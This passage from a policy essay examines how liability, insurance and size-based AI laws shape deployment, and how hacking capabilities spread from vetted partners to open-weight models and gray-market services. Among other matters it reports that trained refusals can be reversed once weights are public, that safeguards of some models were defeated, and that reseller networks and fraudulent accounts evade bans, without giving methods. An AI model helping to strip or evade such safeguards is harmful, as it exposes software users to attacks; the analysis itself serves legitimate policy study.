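The bond rule relied on insurers willing to sell bonds and to charge riskier firms more. With AI, some insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude losses from generative AI. The clauses come from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry. One version excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one excludes only harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability, which applies to practically any use of AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that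 point. The exclusions are optional, so a firm's cover depends on its own policy. A few specialist insurers now sell cover for AI failures.

These exclusions probably make large companies more cautious but have little effect on the smallest ones. A large company whose policy would have paid for the $1 billion fraud now faces the whole $10 million expected loss itself. The start-up with $5 million had little reason to insure in the first place. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys full cover against $100,000 of harm spends 70% of the premium on losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

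A government could require AI deployers to carry insurance, as Texas did with drillers. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that such requirements tend to improve firms' incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful the firms are, and to weaken those incentives when insurers cannot. Observing care may be difficult in AI, since a deployer can rewrite a model's instructions or switch to another model overnight. Even if insurers could not observe care, compulsory insurance would keep out firms that could not afford the premium. In his earlier paper, Shavell also considers making other parties liable, provided they have assets of their own and some control over the firm that causes the harm. The supplier of a start-up's model could meet both conditions.

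### When many firms decide separately

So far the rule has covered one firm at a time. But if a single release is enough to make a capability available, the outcome depends on whether anyone decides to go ahead. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine several well-meaning actors who can each take some step alone and must judge whether it would do more good than harm. Each judgment is slightly wrong. If the step is harmful, a single actor who overestimates its value can cause the harm by taking it, and the more actors there are, the more likely this becomes.

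If each firm independently has a 2 percent chance of deploying a harmful capability, the chance that at least one of n firms deploys it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 9.6 percent for five firms and 63.6 percent for 50. Repeated decisions raise the chance in the same way. If five firms each decide once a year for ten years, with the same independent 2 percent chance each time, they make 50 decisions, and the chance of at least one deployment is again 63.6 percent.

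Real firms read the same research, hire from the same universities and watch the same lawsuits, so their judgments are not independent. If all 50 relied on one safety report and always reached the same conclusion, the chance that any of them deployed would be 2 percent, the same as for a single firm. Suppose instead that the report has a 90 percent chance of being alarming, in which case each firm has a 0.5 percent chance of deploying, and a 10 percent chance of being reassuring, in which case each firm has a 15.5 percent chance. The average is still 2 percent per firm, but the chance that at least one of the 50 deploys is about 30 percent, compared with 63.6 percent if they judged independently.

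Access matters at least as much, since even a reckless firm can't release a capability it doesn't have. If only three of the 50 firms have the capability, the chance that at least one of them deploys it is 5.9 percent. The chance that any of the 50 does so rises to 63.6 percent if one of the three publishes a model that the other 47 can use.

Coordination can lower the risk further. If five firms agree that none will deploy unless at least three of them think it safe, and their errors are independent, the chance of a harmful release drops from 9.6 percent to less than 0.01 percent. Bostrom and his coauthors argue that even without a formal agreement, someone who wants to act should treat others' reluctance as evidence of having misjudged the situation. Such restraint can keep a useful product from being released when the majority is wrong. It also doesn't stop a hobbyist who never joined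 the agreement, and it can break down if one firm launches and the others start to lose customers.

Combining this with the decision rule helps us guess who the one deployer will be. In the voice example, the start-up with $5 million would deploy unless it thought the chance of disaster was above 40 percent, while the company that could pay in full would deploy only if it thought the chance was below 0.2 percent. The start-up would therefore deploy on almost any view of the danger. Clearview AI, a start-up that sold a kind of face-search tool larger companies had declined to offer, looks like this sort of deployer.

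But companies that can afford to train frontier models may well be optimistic about them, and some large companies have not held back. Suppose five large firms each have a 20 percent chance of deploying a risky capability, because they are confident in their safeguards or expect a large profit, and 45 small firms each have a 2 percent chance. The chance that at least one large firm deploys it is 67 percent, compared with 60 percent for at least one small firm, even though there are nine times as many small firms.

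## Gaps in the rules

A law can change a company's decision to deploy a risky capability only if it covers that company. In the voice-cloning example, the start-up had no financial reason to buy $1 million of safeguards. If a law required every supplier to buy them, the start-up would buy them and launch, because it would still expect a profit of about $1 million. If the law exempted small firms, the start-up would launch without safeguards and could undercut any larger rival that had to pay for them.

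A product can fall outside a rule because the company or its model is too small, because of how the company describes the product, or because of where it operates. Arranging this on purpose is called regulatory arbitrage, but companies often fall outside a rule without trying to. For example, the founders of MorningCall did not stay small to escape the laws on frontier models, which legislators never aimed at them.

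In early December 2026, the main rules were as follows.

| Rule | What brings a company under it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two thresholds | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Supplying such a model in the EU; further duties, by presumption, above 10^25 operations | Applicable since August 2025 |
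| California's SB 243 | Operating a companion chatbot, at any size | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Operating an AI companion, at any size | In force since November 2025 |
| EU KIDS Act | Offering certain services that minors can use, including chatbots; some relief for small firms | Proposed in September 2026 |

### Size

When California's governor signed SB 53, DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. Illinois has since passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares California, Illinois and New York, argues that mandatory transparency is the right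 starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York's law bases its strictest requirements on revenue, which is a poor measure of a laboratory's resources. As IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains, any company above the computing threshold must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and file a disclosure statement with the state. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet on sale would have to publish only the short report. Violations can cost $1 million, or $3 million if repeated, and New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the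 law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

The final text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes a company's own use. But large developers must explain in their plans how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, so the law still applies to some of the models that laboratories now keep to themselves.

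Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must also result from one of a few causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that contributed to 60 separate suicides would not meet this definition.

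Legislators used computing power as a stand-in for capability, and it is becoming a poor one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to a clarification relayed on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), that figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. New York's threshold also counts that stage, so the two figures are comparable.

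Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, because a single model above the threshold is enough, and its largest models may exceed it, according to a reply to the post. But transparency reports are required only for frontier models. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would not need one, and an accident involving only that model would not count as a "critical safety incident" under New York's definition. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway. The gap matters more for a less forthcoming rival that learns to train equally capable models while keeping all of them below the threshold. That rival would have no obligations under either law, even if it had billions in revenue.

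There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation. Saving money is reason enough to train more efficiently. Publishing a safety plan is also cheap for a company of that size, so these laws give it little reason to change how it operates.

A lower threshold would help for a while. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and lets the European Commission designate a model below that level if it is capable enough. Another option is to measure the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories pace themselves with limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan wants to collaborate on shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Pretraining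 loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone would miss abilities gained there.

The federal government can act more flexibly. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licence. That same month, though, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials who can target individual models may not need a computing threshold, so they could act on a powerful model that SB 53 does not cover. But a check before release cannot examine what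 a deployer like MorningCall later builds with the model.

The EU AI Act applies to small deployers on easier terms. They can use simplified technical documentation, and their maximum fines are lower. For a prohibited practice, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly people in ways that cause significant harm, a large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the maximum is whichever is lower. A start-up with €2 million in turnover therefore risks at most €140,000. If it had €5 million in assets, a €35 million fine could take all of them. In 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the relief on documents and penalties to "small mid-caps", the next size of company up.

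### What the product is called

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the maker's claims are important evidence of that intention. *General Wellness* (Food and Drug Administration, 2026) sets out the agency's policy of not enforcing device requirements for low-risk products that their makers promote only for general wellness. Under this policy, a maker can claim that a product helps people relax or manage stress, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. Two chatbots could therefore have the same conversation with an anxious person, yet only the one whose website promised treatment would clearly need review.

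The policy protects a product marketed as "wellness" only if it is also low-risk. However, a company that believes its own label has no reason to ask for a review, so someone else has to notice the danger.

Woebot Health closed its therapy chatbot, Woebot, on 30 June 2025, after working towards FDA authorisation for a treatment based on it. The app had been available since 2017 and used replies that people had written in advance. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news outlet STAT that the app closed mainly because the FDA's requirements were costly and difficult to meet. She also wanted to use large language models, which the agency had not yet worked out how to regulate. This is one founder's explanation, and a start-up can run short of money for many reasons. Still, general-purpose chatbots that did not claim to treat anyone remained on sale. When the FDA's outside advisers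 met in November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices based on generative AI, the agency had yet to authorise one.

Many of Woebot's users may have switched to an established company's chatbot rather than a niche app. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) notes that people already use ChatGPT and Claude for therapeutic and social support, although neither is designed as a companion. The largest companies can therefore use the gap in the rules as well as the smallest, so the gap is poor support for the ordering claim.

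Knox and colleagues define an AI companion by what it does for a person, regardless of what its designer intended. A law that used this definition would be harder to escape by rewording a website. It would also cover many products, including a general assistant, even if only one customer treats it as a friend.

### Where the company operates

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required for testing them. The permit cost $150, and twenty companies already had one. Uber argued that its cars did not need one because a person sat behind the wheel and supervised them. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber loaded them onto a truck bound for Arizona, where it needed no such permit and the governor publicly welcomed the company.

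On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The person supposed to be supervising the car was looking at a phone. The board named that distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

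Uber's move is a clear case of regulatory arbitrage, but it is harder to show that it caused the death. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017, a year before the crash, and might otherwise have tested the same software there with the same inattentive supervisor. However, California required companies to report collisions and the occasions when a person had to take over from the software, and those reports might have exposed the problem earlier. Uber was also one of the world's most valuable private companies, so the case is not evidence that small firms are the ones that exploit gaps.

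An AI company can easily move to another jurisdiction, but moving its office may not put it beyond a state's laws. The RAISE Act covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, and California's companion chatbot law applies to anyone who offers one to users in the state. A distant company escapes these laws mainly because a regulator may struggle to find it or collect penalties. For example, OpenAI, rather than an American regulator, cut off the Singapore maker of the Kumma bear.

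### How much business moves

The best measurement of how much activity a regulatory gap attracts comes from a study of American mortgages, *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), by Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru. A "shadow bank" here is a lender that takes no deposits and so escapes much of the regulation that applies to banks. Shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Some of these lenders, such as Quicken Loans, handled applications almost entirely online.

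Regulation of banks became stricter in those years, but online lending also improved, and either could explain the change. Buchak and his coauthors separated the two by comparing counties. They looked at four new burdens on banks, including higher capital requirements, lawsuits over mortgages and the closure of a lenient regulator, whose banks passed to a stricter one. Each burden affected some banks more than others, and those banks had a larger share of the market in some counties. Where the burden was heavier, banks reduced their lending more, and shadow banks replaced part of it.

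Using a model of the market, the researchers then estimated that regulation accounted for about 60 percent of the growth of all shadow banks, not just the online lenders, and technology for about 30 percent. The online lenders tended to serve more creditworthy borrowers than other shadow banks did, and charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest, apparently because customers would pay for convenience. The business that moves to less regulated firms is therefore not always the riskiest, and customers do not always move to save money.

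The banking rules covered only banks, and other lenders grew, whereas the Texas bond rule covered every producer, and the worst small firms left. If AI follows the same pattern, a costly rule that applies only to large companies will shift some business to small ones, while one that covers every company will push out some of the least careful firms.

The 60 percent figure is not a good estimate for AI. A mortgage from a shadow bank is a close substitute for one from a bank, but a small company usually cannot offer a substitute for a frontier model. Current transparency laws also cost large developers far less than capital requirements cost banks. Arbitrage seems more likely among products built on existing models, where a rival can copy the product and leave out whatever the rule requires. The mortgage study, like the Texas study, concerns a familiar product, so it does not test the ordering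 claim.

### Rules that apply at any size

California and New York have also passed laws that cover a use of AI rather than a type of developer. California's SB 243 applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in the state. The operator must have a published procedure for handling talk of suicide, including referral to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law requires a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm, as well as regular reminders that the companion is not human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

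MorningCall would probably count as a companion in both states, since it remembers earlier calls and maintains a personal relationship with each customer. Its founders would need a plan for a customer who mentioned suicide, but neither law would require them to notice that a customer was doubling a dose of medicine. Rules about a particular use can apply to even the smallest deployer, but they address harms that legislators already know about, so it is still necessary to look for new ones.

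The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act combines rules about use with some relief for small firms. The Digital Services Act, the existing EU law on online platforms, requires platforms to protect minors but exempts micro and small enterprises from that duty (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The proposal would extend safety duties to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use, and to games and app stores. According to LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, penalties could reach 6 percent of global annual revenue.

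*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes proposed duties for chatbot providers. They would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and assess the risks before launch. By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations. There would be an exception for safety, because the chatbot could otherwise miss important context if a child had mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before.

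Small firms would have the same duties, except that they would not have to monitor the risks after launch. This exemption is unfortunate because monitoring might catch gradual harms that a test before launch would probably miss. For example, Roeingh describes a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely, tells them it missed them and encourages them to come back. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot at the expense of other people. EU law defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets, so a free app with 30 staff and two million young users could qualify. An exemption based on the number of users would fit the risk better.

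The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, objects to much of this legislation. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states and argues that many copy measures that have already failed on social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and outright bans. Ambrose says these measures cut children off from useful tools, inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal data, while differing state laws complicate compliance. Ambrose would rather let parents mark a device as a child's once, and require apps that serve age-restricted content to check for that signal. Ambrose also recommends better parental controls and rules for conversations in which a child talks about suicide.

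Supporters of the KIDS Act reply that chatbots create dangers that older laws were not designed for. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) argues that existing EU law does not adequately address emotional dependency or harmful responses to a child in crisis, and calls for independent checks on whether providers comply. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, defends the proposal as "reversing the burden of proof", so that companies must show that their services are safe by design.

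ITIF's argument is strongest against age checks. LaCasse reports that Australia's online safety regulator found teenagers were getting around the country's social media ban fairly easily. The head of the European Consumer Organisation, who wants better protection for children, also doubts that age verification will solve the problem. The argument is much weaker against the limits on memory and simulated relationships, which deal with features particular to chatbots. The two sides largely agree on suicide, since Ambrose recommends addressing the same conversations that the California and New York laws already cover. There is little evidence yet on whether such procedures prevent harm, because the first of these laws took effect only in November 2025.

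## How capabilities reach users without safeguards

In the earlier example of 50 firms, a harmful release became much more likely once one of the three firms that had the capability published a model the others could use. How soon a reckless start-up gets a capability depends on the cost of training and on what the leading developers decide to sell, publish or keep private.

### Why the richest developers get there first

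Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread of capabilities with a simple model. A developer spends an amount i on computing power for training. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, h(i), and algorithms convert the operations into performance:

p = a(h(i))

Here p is a direct measure of performance, such as how well the trained model predicts text. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the same i gives a higher p each year. A given level of performance therefore costs less over time, which lets more developers reach it (the "access effect"). A given budget also buys better performance, which benefits the richest developers too (the "performance effect").

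The cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, and the cost falls to a tenth every two years. A company with $10 million can afford it in two years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 can afford it in eight. But in two years, a laboratory that still spends $100 million will have a model that would cost $1 billion today, and that model may have a new capability that nobody else can afford. In practice, the leaders have also raised their spending faster than others and kept more of their best algorithms secret, so their lead can grow even while older capabilities spread.

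Pilz and colleagues conclude that most dangerous capabilities will appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, but they allow for exceptions. Some specialised models need far less computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. The leaders' advantage also shrinks on tasks where better performance is of little use beyond a certain point. Voice cloning is probably such a task, because once a clone fools the listener, a more accurate one adds little, and small companies can catch up permanently.

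The theory also assumes at first that developers can use only models they train themselves. But a small firm can avoid the cost of training if a large one rents out access to its model or publishes it, or if somebody steals it. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect large laboratories to have a capability first, but how it spreads after that depends on their decisions.

### From vetted customers to modified copies

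Among dangerous capabilities, researchers have measured the spread of hacking skill particularly closely. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. The company wrote in the announcement (quoted in Willison, 2026) that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long.

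Anthropic gave nearly 50 partners access to its Claude Mythos preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws, and later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the model's safety documentation, says that automated classifiers monitor the partners' requests for misuse but do not block them. Anthropic therefore gave up one safeguard for these customers, but it still knew who they were and could withdraw the model. It withdrew the next version, Mythos 5, during the export-control dispute of June 2026, and the notices in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that it later restored access for a set of US organisations.

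OpenAI chose to admit more customers, through a programme that gives more powerful capabilities to those who pass stricter identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April, customers in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. OpenAI followed it with similar versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 version was introduced in August, days after OpenAI announced a delay to its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. When OpenAI later announced a broad release of Astra, it initially reserved the strongest of those abilities for trusted testers.

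Anthropic's restrictions do not bind its rivals, and OpenAI caught up within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports tests suggesting that GPT-5.5, released in April, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics cited the similar scores as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The scores are at least as strong evidence that one company's restraint causes only a short delay when another large company is close behind.

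The next rivals to approach this level were Chinese laboratories that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of Fable, made by the American company Anthropic. If Kratsios is right, a laboratory can copy some capabilities from a rival's product without access to its weights.

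These laboratories did take some precautions. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model before anyone else, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed publishing the model's weights because of the cyber risk. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, in the company's own test on real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version 81 percent, and the older Kimi K3 33.3 percent. The cuts reduced the number of tasks solved by about a tenth, but the released model still solved more than twice as many as Kimi K3.

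Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of its safeguards stop working. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. Before release, it can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

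| Who can use the capability | What the original developer has given up | What still limits misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers | Some refusals and blocking | Vetting, monitoring, bans, withdrawal |
| Customers of a rival laboratory | All control over these customers | The rival's own safeguards |
| Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Monitoring, bans, withdrawal | Trained refusals, and skills left out of training |
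| Anyone with a modified copy | Trained refusals as well | Missing skills, computing costs, criminal law |

### How long the delay is

In its July study, AISI estimated how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. It used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled software does. Eighteen needed only a technical background, and eight needed about ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. For each open-weight model, AISI then found the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates.

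| Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Months between releases | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The costs are calculated from the developers' advertised prices and cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. DeepSeek's model was about 45 times cheaper than the closed model it matched, so an attacker who waits five months can make many more attempts for the same money.

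AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack by themselves. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. Across both kinds of test, the delay was therefore 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

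The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended network. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there were only a few simulated networks. It is also unclear whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. AISI probably overestimated the delay slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible results from the open models.

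Narrower tests can make the delay look shorter than it is. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. Results can depend heavily on the task. When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 with AISI in July 2026, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. But in a test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20.

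AISI's study covered no open model that had matched the big jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI warned that its results could not predict when one would. By October, the research organisation Epoch AI had an estimate of the gap, based on a score that combines the results of many security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which puts the best open model 6 to 7 months behind. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

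AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners in June. About five months later, in November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with enough computing power could run a model of similar skill. AISI concluded that this delay had stayed about the same, although the skill available to everyone had risen a lot.

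Open models trail closed ones by less in general ability than in hacking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the overall performance score of a closed model released 64 days before Kimi's weights. Epoch AI, using its own general index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Moonshot's cuts to the training data may explain part of the difference between the lags in hacking and general ability, but the indexes also measure different things.

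All these figures start from the release of a closed model, but laboratories have their models before release. If Anthropic's staff had Mythos 5 for two months before the partners did, the public was seven months behind the staff.

Incumbents had the hacking capability first, followed by the customers they chose, so the ordering claim is wrong about the capability itself. Other people were probably the first to use it without safeguards, because Anthropic and OpenAI kept at least some control over their customers and nobody controls a downloaded copy. This is an inference from release dates, since someone who modifies a model at home has no reason to announce it. The companies that published the weights were not niche firms either. According to Raschka, the leading American open-weight model in early December came from Amazon.

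A regulator can learn more about what a small criminal group will be able to do next spring by testing the laboratories' models today than by watching the group.

### How much harm open models have done

So far, the spread of these models has been less destructive than some people feared. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence of new damage. Lambert thought a leak would have led to more security incidents, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than causing a sudden change.

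A rush of critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting platform GitLab, in what some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by the earlier argument but is now "nervous" about it, and concedes that "fine" undersells the expensive, forced change ahead in how the industry works with software. Lambert also gives more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

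Lambert was right that the most alarming predictions have not come true, but the calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about how much harm a leak in April would have done. By the time Z.ai published those weights, Anthropic's partners had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. An attacker with the same model in April would have faced software without those fixes. The October PHP flaws are not clear evidence against open models either, because security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI's and Google's models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

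A fix for a software flaw can reveal where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test by Epoch AI in which the open model GLM-5.3 studied Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. But even a very small criminal group could afford $1,000, and the test suggests that software makers now have to deliver fixes much faster.

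### What open models offer in return

AISI does not recommend a ban on open-weight models, and it acknowledges that they have several benefits. A user can run one without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular task, and pay only for the computing. The developer can't change or retire the model afterwards. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

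By running the model themselves, the founders of MorningCall could keep their customers' conversations about illness on their own computers and prevent a supplier's update from changing the voice on the phone overnight. But the developer's filters would no longer screen the calls, and no supplier could cut off the founders' access if something went wrong.

Open models can also help defenders. Many security teams have found that closed models refuse their legitimate requests, and most small organisations are not on Anthropic's list of partners. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article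 calls this overstated. Safeguards on closed models can also fail. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to defeat those of xAI's and Google's models, though a company that still controls its model can at least fix it.

François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, argue that openness improves safety because outsiders can examine a model and build protections for it. They quote an article from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which reports that security experts generally agree that publishing security tools does more good than harm. One reason is that attackers will often get such tools anyway.

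That reason is weaker for the most capable models, because attackers may still get them, but later than defenders. A five-month delay helps if companies use it to fix their software. It helps much less with a hospital's ten-year-old equipment that nobody will ever update, because the equipment will be just as vulnerable when the delay ends. The case for holding back weights therefore depends on how much software people can fix in time. It is stronger for a capability that will soon have a good defence than for one that never will. Image tools built on open models, covered in a later section, are closer to the second kind.

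### The gray market

Most people can't run the best open models themselves. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Someone who wants a model without the usual restrictions may find it easier to pay a seller in the gray market, the trade in AI access and tools outside the channels suppliers permit.

Some sellers offer access to ordinary closed models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it described commercial services that resell access there. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The model's refusals still apply to a reseller's customers, but Anthropic does not know who those customers are, and banning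 one account does little when the reseller has thousands more.

Buyers may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and examined three of them closely. In about 46 percent of the tests to identify the underlying model, the result did not match the advertised model. A reseller can profit by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. If the MorningCall founders bought access through an unofficial service, they might test one model on their parents and unknowingly connect their customers to another, with different safeguards or none.

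Other sellers market directly to criminals. WormGPT, a chatbot advertised on hacking forums in 2023, cost roughly €60 to €100 a month. A rival called FraudGPT cost $200 a month or $1,700 a year, when a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month. *Malla* (2024), by Lin, Cui and colleagues, studied 212 such services. Some ran on open models with few restrictions, while others used mainstream companies' models and hid that they were doing so. The study found that a service could earn as much as $28,000 in two months, which is a good income for one person but very little by the standards of the AI industry.

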